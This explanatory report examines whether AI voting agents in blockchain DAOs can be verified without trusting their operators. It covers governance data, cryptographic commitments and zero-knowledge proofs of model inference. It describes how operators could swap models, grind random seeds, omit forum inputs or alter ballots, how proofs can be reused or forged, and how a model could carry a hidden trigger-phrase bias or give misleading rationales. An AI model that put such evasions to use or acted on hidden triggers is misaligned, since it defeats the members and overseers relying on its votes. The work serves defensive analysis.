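# Whether AI Voting Agents Can Be Made Trustless and Verifiable in Decentralised Governance

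## Blockchain organisations, AI voters and the basic tools

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its rules and treasury in programs on a blockchain and changes them by vote. Members usually vote with tokens, which they can buy and sell, and those with more tokens have more voting power. *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) compares most DAOs to public companies with shareholders, except that no single party counts the votes. Some DAOs run lending markets or exchanges, and the sums can be large. The DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, had a treasury of more than $1.3 billion, according to Entropy Advisors' *Arbitrum DAO* (2025).

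An AI voting agent is a language model, together with its prompt, tools and signing key, that chooses and casts votes in such an organisation. Several projects, including NEAR and Event Horizon, have planned or run such agents. A member who hands a vote to an agent depends on its operator, whoever runs the machine and the software. The operator could swap the model for a cheaper one, edit its instructions or send a ballot that differs from its output, and outsiders could not tell the resulting vote from any other. A claim about the vote is verifiable if an outsider can check it from published evidence. The check is trustless if it relies only on stated cryptographic or economic assumptions, not on any named person or company. Even if a trustless check shows that the model ran exactly as promised, the model can still choose badly, or choose what its principal (the person or group on whose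 behalf it votes) would have opposed.

### Blockchains, tokens and delegates

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. Users submit transactions, and the nodes group them into blocks in an agreed order. Each block contains a short fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone can detect a change to an old entry. A smart contract is a program stored on this ledger. Every node runs it on the same inputs and must reach the same result, so no single node's owner can change the outcome.

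*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a DAO's governance contract as setting out who has the power to decide and how they use it. A second contract lists how many tokens each address holds. An address belongs to whoever has its secret key, and since the ledger normally records no names, one person can hold many addresses.

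Token holders who do not want to vote themselves can assign their voting power to a delegate. They keep the tokens and can take the voting power back at any time. In most DAOs, a wallet can name only one delegate, who votes with all the wallet's voting power on every proposal.

### From forum post to execution

Suppose a member of the Arbitrum DAO wants the treasury to fund a grant programme. The member first posts the idea on the DAO's forum, where discussion lasts at least seven days. A poll follows on Snapshot, a website for voting off-chain (outside the blockchain). Voters sign a message with their key and pay no transaction fee, and Snapshot weighs each ballot by the tokens the address held at a fixed earlier moment. The poll does not itself move any money. Arbitrum uses it to gauge opinion, but in many smaller DAOs it is the only vote, and a few trusted keyholders then carry out the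 result by hand.

If the proposal does well in the poll, it moves to a binding on-chain vote through Tally, a second voting site. It now contains the exact instruction the contract will run, such as a transfer of a stated sum to a stated address. Delegates vote for, against or abstain, and the contract adds up the weights. In March 2025 a spending proposal in Arbitrum needed more than half the votes and a quorum, or minimum turnout, of 3%; a change to the DAO's constitution or core software needed a 5% quorum. A voter can replace a ballot on Snapshot until the poll closes, but the most common on-chain contracts accept only one ballot per address, so an agent cannot correct a mistaken vote there.

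A passed proposal usually waits in a timelock, a fixed delay before the contract executes it. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, treat this delay as a review window in which anyone can compare the queued instruction with what voters approved. They say it protects the treasury only if somebody both spots the problem and has the authority to cancel. Entropy Advisors estimates that the whole process takes about five weeks when all goes smoothly, and often much longer.

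### Turnout and concentration

Two recent studies measured who votes. Madhwal and colleagues took data on 54 DAOs from Tally on 5 October 2026. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, using token holdings from September 2025.

| Measure | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Voting addresses as a share of registered delegates | 3.2% (median DAO) | Madhwal and colleagues |
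| Votes cast as a share of all tokens | 4.3% (median DAO) | Madhwal and colleagues |
| Largest delegate's share of delegated voting power | 42% (median DAO) | Madhwal and colleagues |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 98% (median DAO) | Madhwal and colleagues |
| DAOs where the largest delegate alone can meet the quorum | 24 of 38 | Madhwal and colleagues |
| Eligible tokens registered to vote, where registration is required | 21% (mean of 36 DAOs) | Pahari and colleagues |
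| DAOs where ten holders have over half the voting power | 39 of 48 | Pahari and colleagues |

The 4.3% figure somewhat understates turnout because it counts tokens in a DAO's own treasury and tokens that employees have not yet earned. These made up about a fifth of the supply in the median DAO that Pahari and colleagues studied, and leaving them out would raise the figure to perhaps 5.5%. A delegate who can meet a quorum alone can still lose if other delegates vote against. Dormant organisations do not explain the pattern. Fewer than half of the 54 DAOs had finished a vote in the previous year, but the largest delegate could still meet the quorum alone in 14 of the 23 active DAOs with usable data. The Tally sample excludes DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, and their figures may differ.

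Some votes are missing because token holders cannot cast them, not because of apathy. On average, exchanges hold more than 10% of eligible tokens in their wallets. Their customers generally cannot vote with these tokens, so an AI voter would not help them.

### The case for AI voters

For the rest, time is a large part of the problem. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs to test an AI voter in *DAO-AI*, and 890 came from the exchange Balancer alone. Few holders will read hundreds of proposals about fees and grant budgets, and someone with a small stake gains almost nothing by doing so.

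Delegation was supposed to solve this. But token holders have to find delegates who share their views, and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that Tally offered little help. Users could sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random. Sorting by voting power can only help the most powerful delegates gain more. These problems also occur outside DAOs. The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) lists low participation and concentrated votes among the problems of systems that let people either vote or delegate, including shareholder voting.

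Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has made the best-known case for AI voters. In January 2026 he called token voting inefficient and open to capture, and suggested using AI to reduce decision fatigue, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). In February he posted a fuller plan on X. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) quotes its premise that DAOs face "many thousands of decisions" and that most people lack the time or skill to be expert in even one field. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, Buterin objects that delegation disempowers the people who use it, because they lose their influence once they have picked a delegate and a small group ends up deciding.

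Taken literally, that complaint is overstated, since holders can withdraw a delegation at any time, but it has merit in practice. Governance contracts commonly fix everyone's voting power around the time a vote opens, so a holder who learns mid-vote that a delegate has voted the wrong way withdraws too late to affect that vote.

Buterin proposed giving each person a private language model trained on that person's past messages and stated values. It would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to its owner. Other agents would summarise public debate, and betting markets on whether a proposal will pass would filter out spam. If a decision depends on confidential material, such as a job application, the agents would work inside protected hardware or through multi-party computation, in which several machines compute a result together without any of them having access to all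 the data. Voters would also prove that they are eligible without revealing their address or their choice, to protect against bribery and coercion. Buterin opposed having one central AI decide for everybody, calling "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea and "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong".

Some in the industry doubt that attention is what DAOs lack. Weiss reports that Ali Yahya, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks a decade of DAOs has shown direct democracy to be "a bad idea", though he still hopes for better designs. Another investor, Jake Brukhman, replied that the real governing had happened almost everywhere except on the blockchain. If Brukhman is right, personal agents would vote on matters that people had already settled elsewhere. The plan also leaves the weight of each token unchanged. Agents could bring in many holders who don't vote now,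 which would dilute the influence of the largest delegates, but a person with a thousand times the tokens would still have a thousand times the voting power. Buterin kept returning to the subject. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Questions the “Democracy” of Web3 Governance* quotes his March 2026 post on the need to rethink when and how it makes sense to build "democratic things".

### The parts of an agent

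A voting agent is built around a model, a large file of numbers (its parameters) that turns input text into output text. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while other models stay on a company's servers and outsiders can use them only through an interface. The prompt is the text given to the model on each run. It normally includes the mandate, which sets out what the principal values, which kinds of vote the agent may cast and when that permission expires.

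The rest of the input changes from vote to vote. Retrieved documents are the proposal, the forum thread and anything else the software fetches. Memory is what the software keeps from earlier runs, such as notes on past votes or corrections from the principal. Tools are programs the model can call to look something up or take an action. The signing key is the secret number used to sign the model's answer as a ballot.

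The system that Capponi and colleagues built has most of these parts. It starts from the web address of a Snapshot proposal. One tool fetches the proposal and past votes, and another reads the forum thread and scores its sentiment. A third tracks how ballots have come in over time, and the last collects the token's price and the amount of money in the protocol. The software combines all this into a prompt to choose the option that best serves the organisation's long-term growth, and the model returns one option with a written justification. The system only recommends a vote and has no key to cast one.

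Even this simple design leaves plenty to check. The researchers chose long-term growth as the agent's mandate, but a member who cares more about safety or fees might want a different vote. The prompt also includes the state of the voting, so the same agent could give different answers on different days without any tampering.

### Why somebody has to run the model

A language model takes too much computation to run in a smart contract, where every node would run it and no operator would be needed. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, with 5 for a multiplication and 3 for an addition. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly one of each per parameter to produce a single fragment of a word, or about 56 billion gas before any charge for memory. In late 2025 an Ethereum block had room for 60 million gas, and a new block came every 12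 seconds. The model would therefore occupy the entire network for about three hours per word fragment, or nearly 20 minutes if blocks were ten times as large.

Another obstacle, besides cost, is that a blockchain needs deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, because its nodes must agree on every digit. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* contrasts such rules with the less predictable judgement of an emperor or a judge. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and even without it, different chips can round the same sums differently. A contract also cannot open a web page to read the forum.

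So the model runs on an ordinary computer, and the contract receives only the finished ballot. That computer may be the member's own laptop, which makes the member both principal and operator. More often it will belong to a company, because that is easier. DAO members have given up votes for convenience before. On Curve, a large exchange, token holders must lock up their tokens for four years to get the full share of profits. Many let a service called Convex do this for them and give up their voting rights in return. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53% of Curve's voting power.

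### Hashes, commitments, signatures and Merkle trees

Nearly every method for checking an operator uses the same few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a method for finding two inputs with the same hash. If an operator publishes the hash of a model file, anyone who has the file can hash it too and check whether the two hashes match.

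A commitment fixes a piece of data in advance without necessarily revealing it. Suppose an agent has chosen "yes" and its operator wants to lock that in before the vote closes. Publishing the hash of "yes" would reveal the choice, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare. Instead, the operator adds a long random number to the word and publishes the hash of the two together. When voting ends, the operator reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Switching to "no" would require finding another number that gives the same hash.

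A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a message. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, can be illustrated with small numbers. A voter publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign the message 4, she raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches her message. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the secret number from the public ones. Ethereum uses a different scheme that also pairs a secret key with a public one. When a contract receives a ballot from an AI agent, this signature is typically all it can check about the sender, and the signature looks the same whether the model chose the vote or the operator typed it in.

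A Merkle tree lets one hash represent a whole collection. If an agent has read four documents, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each one, hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. The operator needs to publish only the root. To prove later that C was in the collection, the operator shows C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, and anyone can recompute the root from these. The proof stays short as the collection grows, with 20 hashes needed for a million documents. But the operator chooses which documents to include. An operator who left out a critical forum post, or added a document that the model never saw, could still publish a root that passes all these checks.

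## What an outsider would have to check in one AI vote

Suppose a DAO is holding a seven-day vote on whether to send $2 million from its treasury to a software team. One member has delegated 40,000 tokens to an address that an AI voting agent controls. The agent uses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which its operator runs on a rented computer. It reads its mandate, the proposal and the forum thread, about 9,000 words in all, and writes about 600 words that end in a vote "for". That is 12,000 text tokens read and 800 written; text tokens are word fragments, unrelated to the tokens that carry votes. A single data-centre graphics card can do this in under a minute. Doing it in a smart contract would take Ethereum's entire capacity for about five years, at the prices and block size of late 2025.

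The agent's software then signs a ballot and sends it to the voting contract. With the most common on-chain contracts, the public record shows the voter's address, the proposal's number, the choice, the voting power and sometimes a short written reason. An outsider can see that someone with the right key voted "for" with 40,000 tokens, and that the contract accepted only one ballot from that address. The member's delegation is also on the blockchain. But the record doesn't include any model, prompt or forum thread, and the operator could have typed the reason by hand.

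### Seven claims

To treat this ballot as the agent's vote, an outsider would need evidence for seven claims.

1. The principal authorised the agent. The delegation gives the address its voting power, but the contract has no record of the mandate. The operator could vote on a kind of proposal that the member had excluded, or keep voting after the permission expired. A thief who stole the signing key could do the same.

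2. The model, prompt and code are those the operator committed to in advance. Otherwise the operator could run a cheaper model or add a line to the prompt that favours this team. The commitment has to come before the proposal. An operator who can still edit the prompt afterwards can try different versions until one gives the desired answer, and then commit to that one.

3. The inputs were authentic, complete under a stated rule, and timely. The operator could leave out the sharpest criticism on the forum. A moderator could delete it, and the team asking for the money could rewrite its proposal after the agent has read it. The rule might be "the proposal and every reply, as they stood at the end of day five". It must also settle what to cut if the thread is too long for the model, because anyone who decides that case by case can steer the vote.

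4. The output follows from that program and those inputs. Even with the right files in place, the operator could skip the run and invent an answer, or repeat it and keep the answer they prefer. The company that rents out the computer could also interfere.

5. The rationale is the model's own text and bears on the choice. The operator could write the reasons or polish the model's. The model can also mislead without anyone's help, by producing plausible reasons that had little to do with its choice.

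6. The ballot cast equals the output and counts once. The operator could sign "against" when the model wrote "for". Honest mistakes matter here too: many contracts use 0 for "against" and 1 for "for", and software that mixes them up would reverse votes. A service that forwards ballots could drop this one, and a faulty contract could count it twice.

7. Nobody could change any of this in secret, and someone named can stop it. A developer who can update the agent or the voting contract could undo all the other checks. If the agent goes wrong on day six, somebody needs the authority to halt it or to cancel the transfer during the timelock. That person could abuse the power by blocking votes they dislike, so their name and powers should be public.

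A public register of agents does little to verify the first claim. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, and anyone can register one. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has data up to September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations under the standard from 321,100 addresses. On the Avalanche network, 54 addresses had registered an average of more than 30 agents each, and elsewhere the pattern looked like people opening many wallets in the hope of free tokens. An entry shows that somebody created it, but it contains nothing from the member whose votes the agent uses. Few of these agents are likely to be voters anyway, since only 10 of the 855 projects classified in the paper described agents as taking part in governance.

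A contract that enforces the mandate would be stronger evidence. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission policy as a function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". The blockchain must refuse any transaction that gets a "deny". The member in the example could use such a policy to stop the agent from voting on transfers above $1 million, or from voting at all after the end of the year. The contract could enforce both limits without any information about the model.

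Proofs can also show less than they seem to. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*, an August 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, is a solo developer's account of such gaps in his or her own voting system. Voters send encrypted ballots with a proof that each comes from an entry in a Merkle tree of voters. The proof includes a one-time number, and the contract rejects any number it has already received. The standard software always gives a voter the same number for a given vote, but the proof does not enforce this, so someone with modified software can choose a new number and vote again. The proof is also tied to the encrypted ballot by the ballot's hash, but it does not show that the ballot contains the voter's true weight. The coordinator, who runs the count, chooses a batch of 100 ballots, and a second proof shows that they were added up correctly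 but not that they were the ballots people sent.

The developer also found that someone could reuse a valid tally proof for a different vote, because the proof did not include the vote's number. Similarly, if a proof that an AI agent chose "for" does not identify the $2 million proposal, the agent's operator could attach it to next month's proposal.

### Claims 2 to 4 as a formula

Let *W* be the model's weights (its parameters), *P* the prompt and code, *X* the inputs, and *r* the random seed, a number that determines all the random choices the model makes while writing. Let *F* be the procedure that runs the model and *y* its output. The operator publishes a commitment to each of the four ingredients, written *c* with the matching letter. Claims 2 to 4 then amount to this statement:

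$$\exists\, W,P,X,r:\; c_W=\mathrm{Com}(W),\; c_P=\mathrm{Com}(P),\; c_X=\mathrm{Com}(X),\; c_r=\mathrm{Com}(r),\; R(X,T)=1,\; y=F(W,P,X,r)$$

The operator must show that they have weights, a prompt, inputs and a seed that match the published commitments, that the inputs satisfy the selection rule *R* at the cut-off time *T*, and that running the model with all four gives the output *y*. Proving only that such files exist is not enough, because many possible files share any given hash.

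The first two equations express claim 2, and the last expresses claim 4. Claim 3 depends on *R*, the hardest part to check. No calculation on the operator's files can establish that the forum contained exactly the posts in *X* at the end of day five, because that is a fact about the forum's server.

The formula also doesn't show when the operator published each commitment, which matters most for the seed. Suppose the model would vote "for" in only 10% of runs. An operator who can try 20 seeds has an 88% chance of getting at least one "for" (1 − 0.9²⁰), and that run would still satisfy every equation. To prevent this, the operator could take the seed from the hash of a block that appears after the commitment to *X*. Anyone could then look up the seed, so it would need no commitment of its own.

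*F* also needs an exact definition. Many services let users switch off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most likely next fragment. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with two small open-weight models on 100 prompts. The outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers. The researchers attribute this to differences in software and to the inconsistent arithmetic of graphics cards. So the definition of *F* has to specify the software and the arithmetic, or the check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator might exploit that tolerance.

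### How much trust remains

Xia and colleagues set out what any such check must achieve in their Agent-Blockchain Interaction Model of May 2026. They call the requirement verification soundness:

$$V(t,\pi)=\text{accept}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{output}(t)=\text{claimed}(t)$$

Here *t* is a transaction, such as the agent's ballot, π is the accompanying evidence, and *V* is the procedure that accepts or rejects the two together. The condition is that *V* may accept only if the output claimed in the transaction is correct. An ordinary ballot carries no evidence besides its signature, which in the model counts as a "null proof". A contract that accepts such ballots from AI agents fails the condition because it would accept false claims as well as true ones.

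A procedure that rejected every ballot would satisfy the condition, so a DAO also needs honest ballots to pass within the seven days. The condition does not cover whether the member authorised the vote or whether the forum posts were real.

Xia and colleagues also count the fewest parties that each kind of check requires people to trust, beyond the blockchain itself.

| Evidence | What has to hold | Trusted parties |
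|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of the computation | Standard cryptographic assumptions | 0 |
| Re-running the model and disputing wrong results | At least one honest challenger acts in time | 1 |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer is honest | 1 |
| Committee or group of attesters | Several parties are honest | 2 or more |

This makes "trustless" a matter of degree, but the count is a crude measure. Disputes and attested hardware both score 1, but the honest challenger in a dispute can be anyone, while the hardware manufacturer is one particular company. Only disputes are therefore trustless in the sense of relying on no named party. A committee scores worse than a single manufacturer even if seven of its ten members would have to collude to cheat. Zero-knowledge proofs don't always score 0. The proofs in the test voting system above depended on secret random numbers that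 the developer generated alone and was supposed to destroy. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so voters had to trust the developer. Larger projects reduce this risk by having many people contribute to the secret numbers, since one honest contributor is enough to prevent forgery.

Economic guarantees also vary in strength. Eigen Labs' *Verifiable AI for Crypto Governance* describes the company's own product, in which a service commits to a particular model, weights and prompts, with money at stake if it breaks that commitment. If an operator would lose $100,000 for cheating, but the recipients of a $2 million transfer would pay the operator more than that for a false ballot, the deposit offers little protection.

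A single vote can also combine several levels of trust. A zero-knowledge proof might let the outsider check the agent's computation without trusting anyone, but the outsider would still have to trust the one company whose server supplies the forum thread and the one person who can cancel the transfer. Calling the whole vote trustless because of the proof would be misleading. Even for the computation alone, Xia and colleagues judged in May 2026 that no method gave strong enough guarantees for high-stakes autonomous decisions by large language models, which would presumably include a decision on a $2 million transfer.

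### Closed and open models

These checks are harder with a closed model, whose weights stay on its developer's servers. The developer could publish a hash of the weights, but outsiders would not have the file to compare with it, so they would have to trust the developer on claim 2. They also could not rerun the model to check claim 4. The developer could solve both problems by supplying zero-knowledge proofs or using attested hardware, but a DAO cannot do this itself.

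Without the developer's help, outsiders can only study the answers. Cai and colleagues treat this as a statistical test of whether the service's answers follow the same probabilities as the advertised model's. They trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of several models from those of compressed versions, which store each parameter with fewer digits and cost less to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A second test, which compares large samples of text, did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model. The most sensitive software method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of text. It requires a copy of the real model, so it can't be used to check closed models.

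A dishonest service could also recognise test questions and use the real model only for those. It would have good reason to cheat only when a vote involves a large sum, such as $2 million.

Resellers add another party who might cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. They tested 24 model offerings from three such sellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to special prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers chose popular sellers that covered many models, so the failure rate may not apply to the whole market. A failed test is also evidence of a swap rather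 than proof. They add that a service that passes once could still swap models on later requests. This matters for voting because an agent may cast only a few important votes a year, and a single swapped answer could decide one.

Even an honest developer may answer with a different model than the operator requested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how Anthropic screened prompts to its Claude Fable 5 model for topics such as cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. The company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Operators who connect their own software to the model get a refusal by default, but Anthropic's documentation explains how to have a second model retry the request automatically. In June, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for how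 it handled separate safeguards on requests about developing language models, and would make those switches visible too. A DAO proposal to fix a security hole in a contract could plausibly trigger a cybersecurity filter, and a model the member never chose would then decide the vote.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. An auditor gets access to each model once, before it goes into service, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use certain secret words more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later check a published summary for those words. The check reliably detected swaps between models of different families or sizes. But if the service produces the summary and the answer separately, a genuine summary does not prove where the answer came from. In a vote,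 the promised model could have written the rationale while another model chose "for". The method also requires the service to cooperate and everyone else to trust the auditor.

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, and they are only somewhat less capable than the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a public closed model had first reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. A delay of three to six months seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of being able to check claims 2 and 4, since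 a model from last summer can read a grant proposal well.

These figures describe the strongest open-weight models, though, which are very large. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, well over a hundred times as many as the model in the example. A smaller model takes less computation to check but is usually worse at the job.

Open weights do not reveal how a model was trained. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the full recipe for the training data. Someone could train a model to favour proposals that contain a certain phrase, and its hash would still match the commitment. Xia and colleagues list such hidden behaviour among the threats to AI agents on blockchains and call it "completely unexplored" in that setting.

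### A correct run and a good decision

All seven claims could hold for a vote that turns out badly. Eigen Labs reports results from CHANCERY, a test of whether models can tell if a company's proposed action complies with its charter and the law. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 75.2% right, and specialised AI agents reached 78.1%. Newer models would probably do much better, but a proof of correct computation would still be valid for any answers they got wrong.

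In the $2 million vote, the model might choose "for" because most of the forum thread praises the team, even though the team's friends wrote most of that praise. The DAO may then waste its money even if the posts are authentic, the agent read all of them and the program ran as promised. Or the team may be excellent, but the member wanted the DAO to save the money and had written only a vague mandate about long-term growth. The vote might then be good for the DAO without representing the member.

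Conversely, an operator who noticed the friendly posts might override the model and sign "against". That could save the DAO $2 million, but the ballot would fail claim 6, and a sound check should reject it. The member agreed to let a particular model vote under a particular mandate, and did not authorise the operator to change the vote.

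## Proving the model's computation with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that the committed model, prompt and inputs produced the agent's output (claims 2 and 4), without anyone having to trust the operator. The operator runs the model, records the intermediate results and computes the proof from them. Anyone can then check the proof, usually in under a minute, without rerunning the model or downloading its weights.

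### From decimals to integers

The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a plain Merkle root for this. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can convert it the same way, compute the root and compare it with the published one.

Language models normally compute with rounded decimals, called floating-point numbers, and the order in which they are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A proof requires a single correct result, so the operator converts the model to a version that uses only integers. If the unit is 1/64, a weight of 0.37 becomes 24, because 24/64, or 0.375, is the closest multiple.

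The proof system also keeps only the remainder of each number after division by a large prime, *p*, which is 2,130,706,433 in Sable. Remainders make the random checks below reliable, but they can hide a wrong total. If *p* were 101, then 60 + 60 would leave 19, and an operator could present 19 as the true sum. Solberg prevents this by also proving that the values are too small for any total to reach *p*. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers stays below about 540 million, well under Sable's prime.

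### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose one step multiplies the inputs *X* by the weights *W* to get *Y*:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Redoing this by hand is easy, but real matrices have thousands of rows. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut to prove runs of ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of the DeepSeek-V3 model. After the operator has committed to all three matrices, the checker picks a random number *z* and uses its powers to combine the entries of *Y* into a single number. If *X* has *n* columns and *W* has *b*, with rows and columns numbered from 0, a correct product satisfies

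$$\sum_{r,c} z^{br+c}\,Y_{rc}=\sum_{k} x_k w_k,\qquad x_k=\sum_{r} z^{br}X_{rk},\quad w_k=\sum_{c} z^{c}W_{kc}$$

With *z* = 2, the left side is 19 + 2×22 + 4×43 + 8×50 = 635. On the right, the columns of *X* give 13 and 18 and the rows of *W* give 17 and 23, so the total is 13×17 + 18×23, which is also 635. For 12,000 text tokens and a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this method reduces the number of steps to prove from about 200 billion to 66 million.

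The right side is still a sum of *n* products. A protocol called sumcheck, which Sable and many other systems use, halves the length of such a sum in each round. In the small example, one round is enough:

1. The prover (the operator's software) draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line 13 + 5*t* passes through 13 at *t* = 0 and 18 at *t* = 1, and 17 + 6*t* does the same for 17 and 23.
2. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, *g*(*t*) = 221 + 163*t* + 30*t*².
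3. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 221 + 414 = 635.
4. The checker picks a random *t*, say 3, and computes *g*(3) = 980.
5. The prover uses the commitments to show that the two lines equal 28 and 35 at *t* = 3. Since 28×35 = 980, the check passes.

Suppose the operator had changed the 19 in *Y* to 20. The combined total would be 636, and the prover would need a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 636. One such formula is 222 + 162*t* + 30*t*², but at *t* = 3 it gives 978 instead of 980. A false quadratic formula can match the true one at no more than two values of *t*. Sable picks *t* at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so there is almost no chance that it picks one of those two values and the cheating goes undetected.

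A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. A smart contract can't exchange messages with an operator for every step of a model, so the software derives each "random" number from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can't choose the numbers, and anyone can recompute them later.

### Softmax and other non-linear steps

Some steps use operations other than addition and multiplication. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn the model's scores for earlier words into positive weights that add up to 1. The operator looks up each exponential in a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair used is in the table, rather than proving the calculation itself. Sable's table has 67 million rows.

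A method called LogUp proves all the lookups together. Write each table row as a single number *t*ⱼ, let *m*ⱼ be the number of times the model used that row, and let *f*ᵢ be the values the model looked up. For a random α, honest lookups satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha-f_i}=\sum_j\frac{m_j}{\alpha-t_j}$$

If the model used row 3 twice and row 5 once, both sides equal 2/(α−3) + 1/(α−5). An invented row 6 would add 1/(α−6) to the left side, and no row in the table could add a matching term to the right.

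Taking remainders also allows cheating when there are *p* or more lookups. An operator who used the invented row exactly *p* times would add *p*/(α−6), which has a remainder of zero, so the check would miss it. A run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than *p*. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion or fewer.

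Other steps don't need a table. For example, to prove that the square root of 30, rounded down, is 5, ZK-DeepSeek would show that 5² is at most 30 and 6² is greater than 30.

### The integer model is a different model

The proof covers the integer model, which does not always behave like the original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Wikipedia text and found that they disagreed on the most likely next token 13.7% of the time. For FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Solberg reports disagreement of 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

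These numbers overstate the loss in ability, because many disagreements are between equally good words. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But an integer version and its original will almost certainly write different text over an 800-token answer, and they may vote differently on a close question.

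A careless conversion can do far more damage. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes an early version of the small model TinyLlama that kept one set of intermediate values to only 12 bits. The model produced nonsense, but a proof that it had run correctly would still have been valid. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the output.

The simplest solution is for the member to try the integer model on past proposals and then adopt it as the agent, so that the original model no longer matters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves answers from models that run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Its checks accepted all of the millions of honest calculations tested across five models. However, the largest proof with a stated size and time took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

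### Progress since 2024

The table starts with two older systems whose figures come from dcolley's survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per inference | under 200 KB | – | GPU |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | – | – | one CPU core |
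| NanoZK (March 2026) | 12 layers | – | 83 KB | – | – |
| DeepProve (June 2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds | – |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds | one H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

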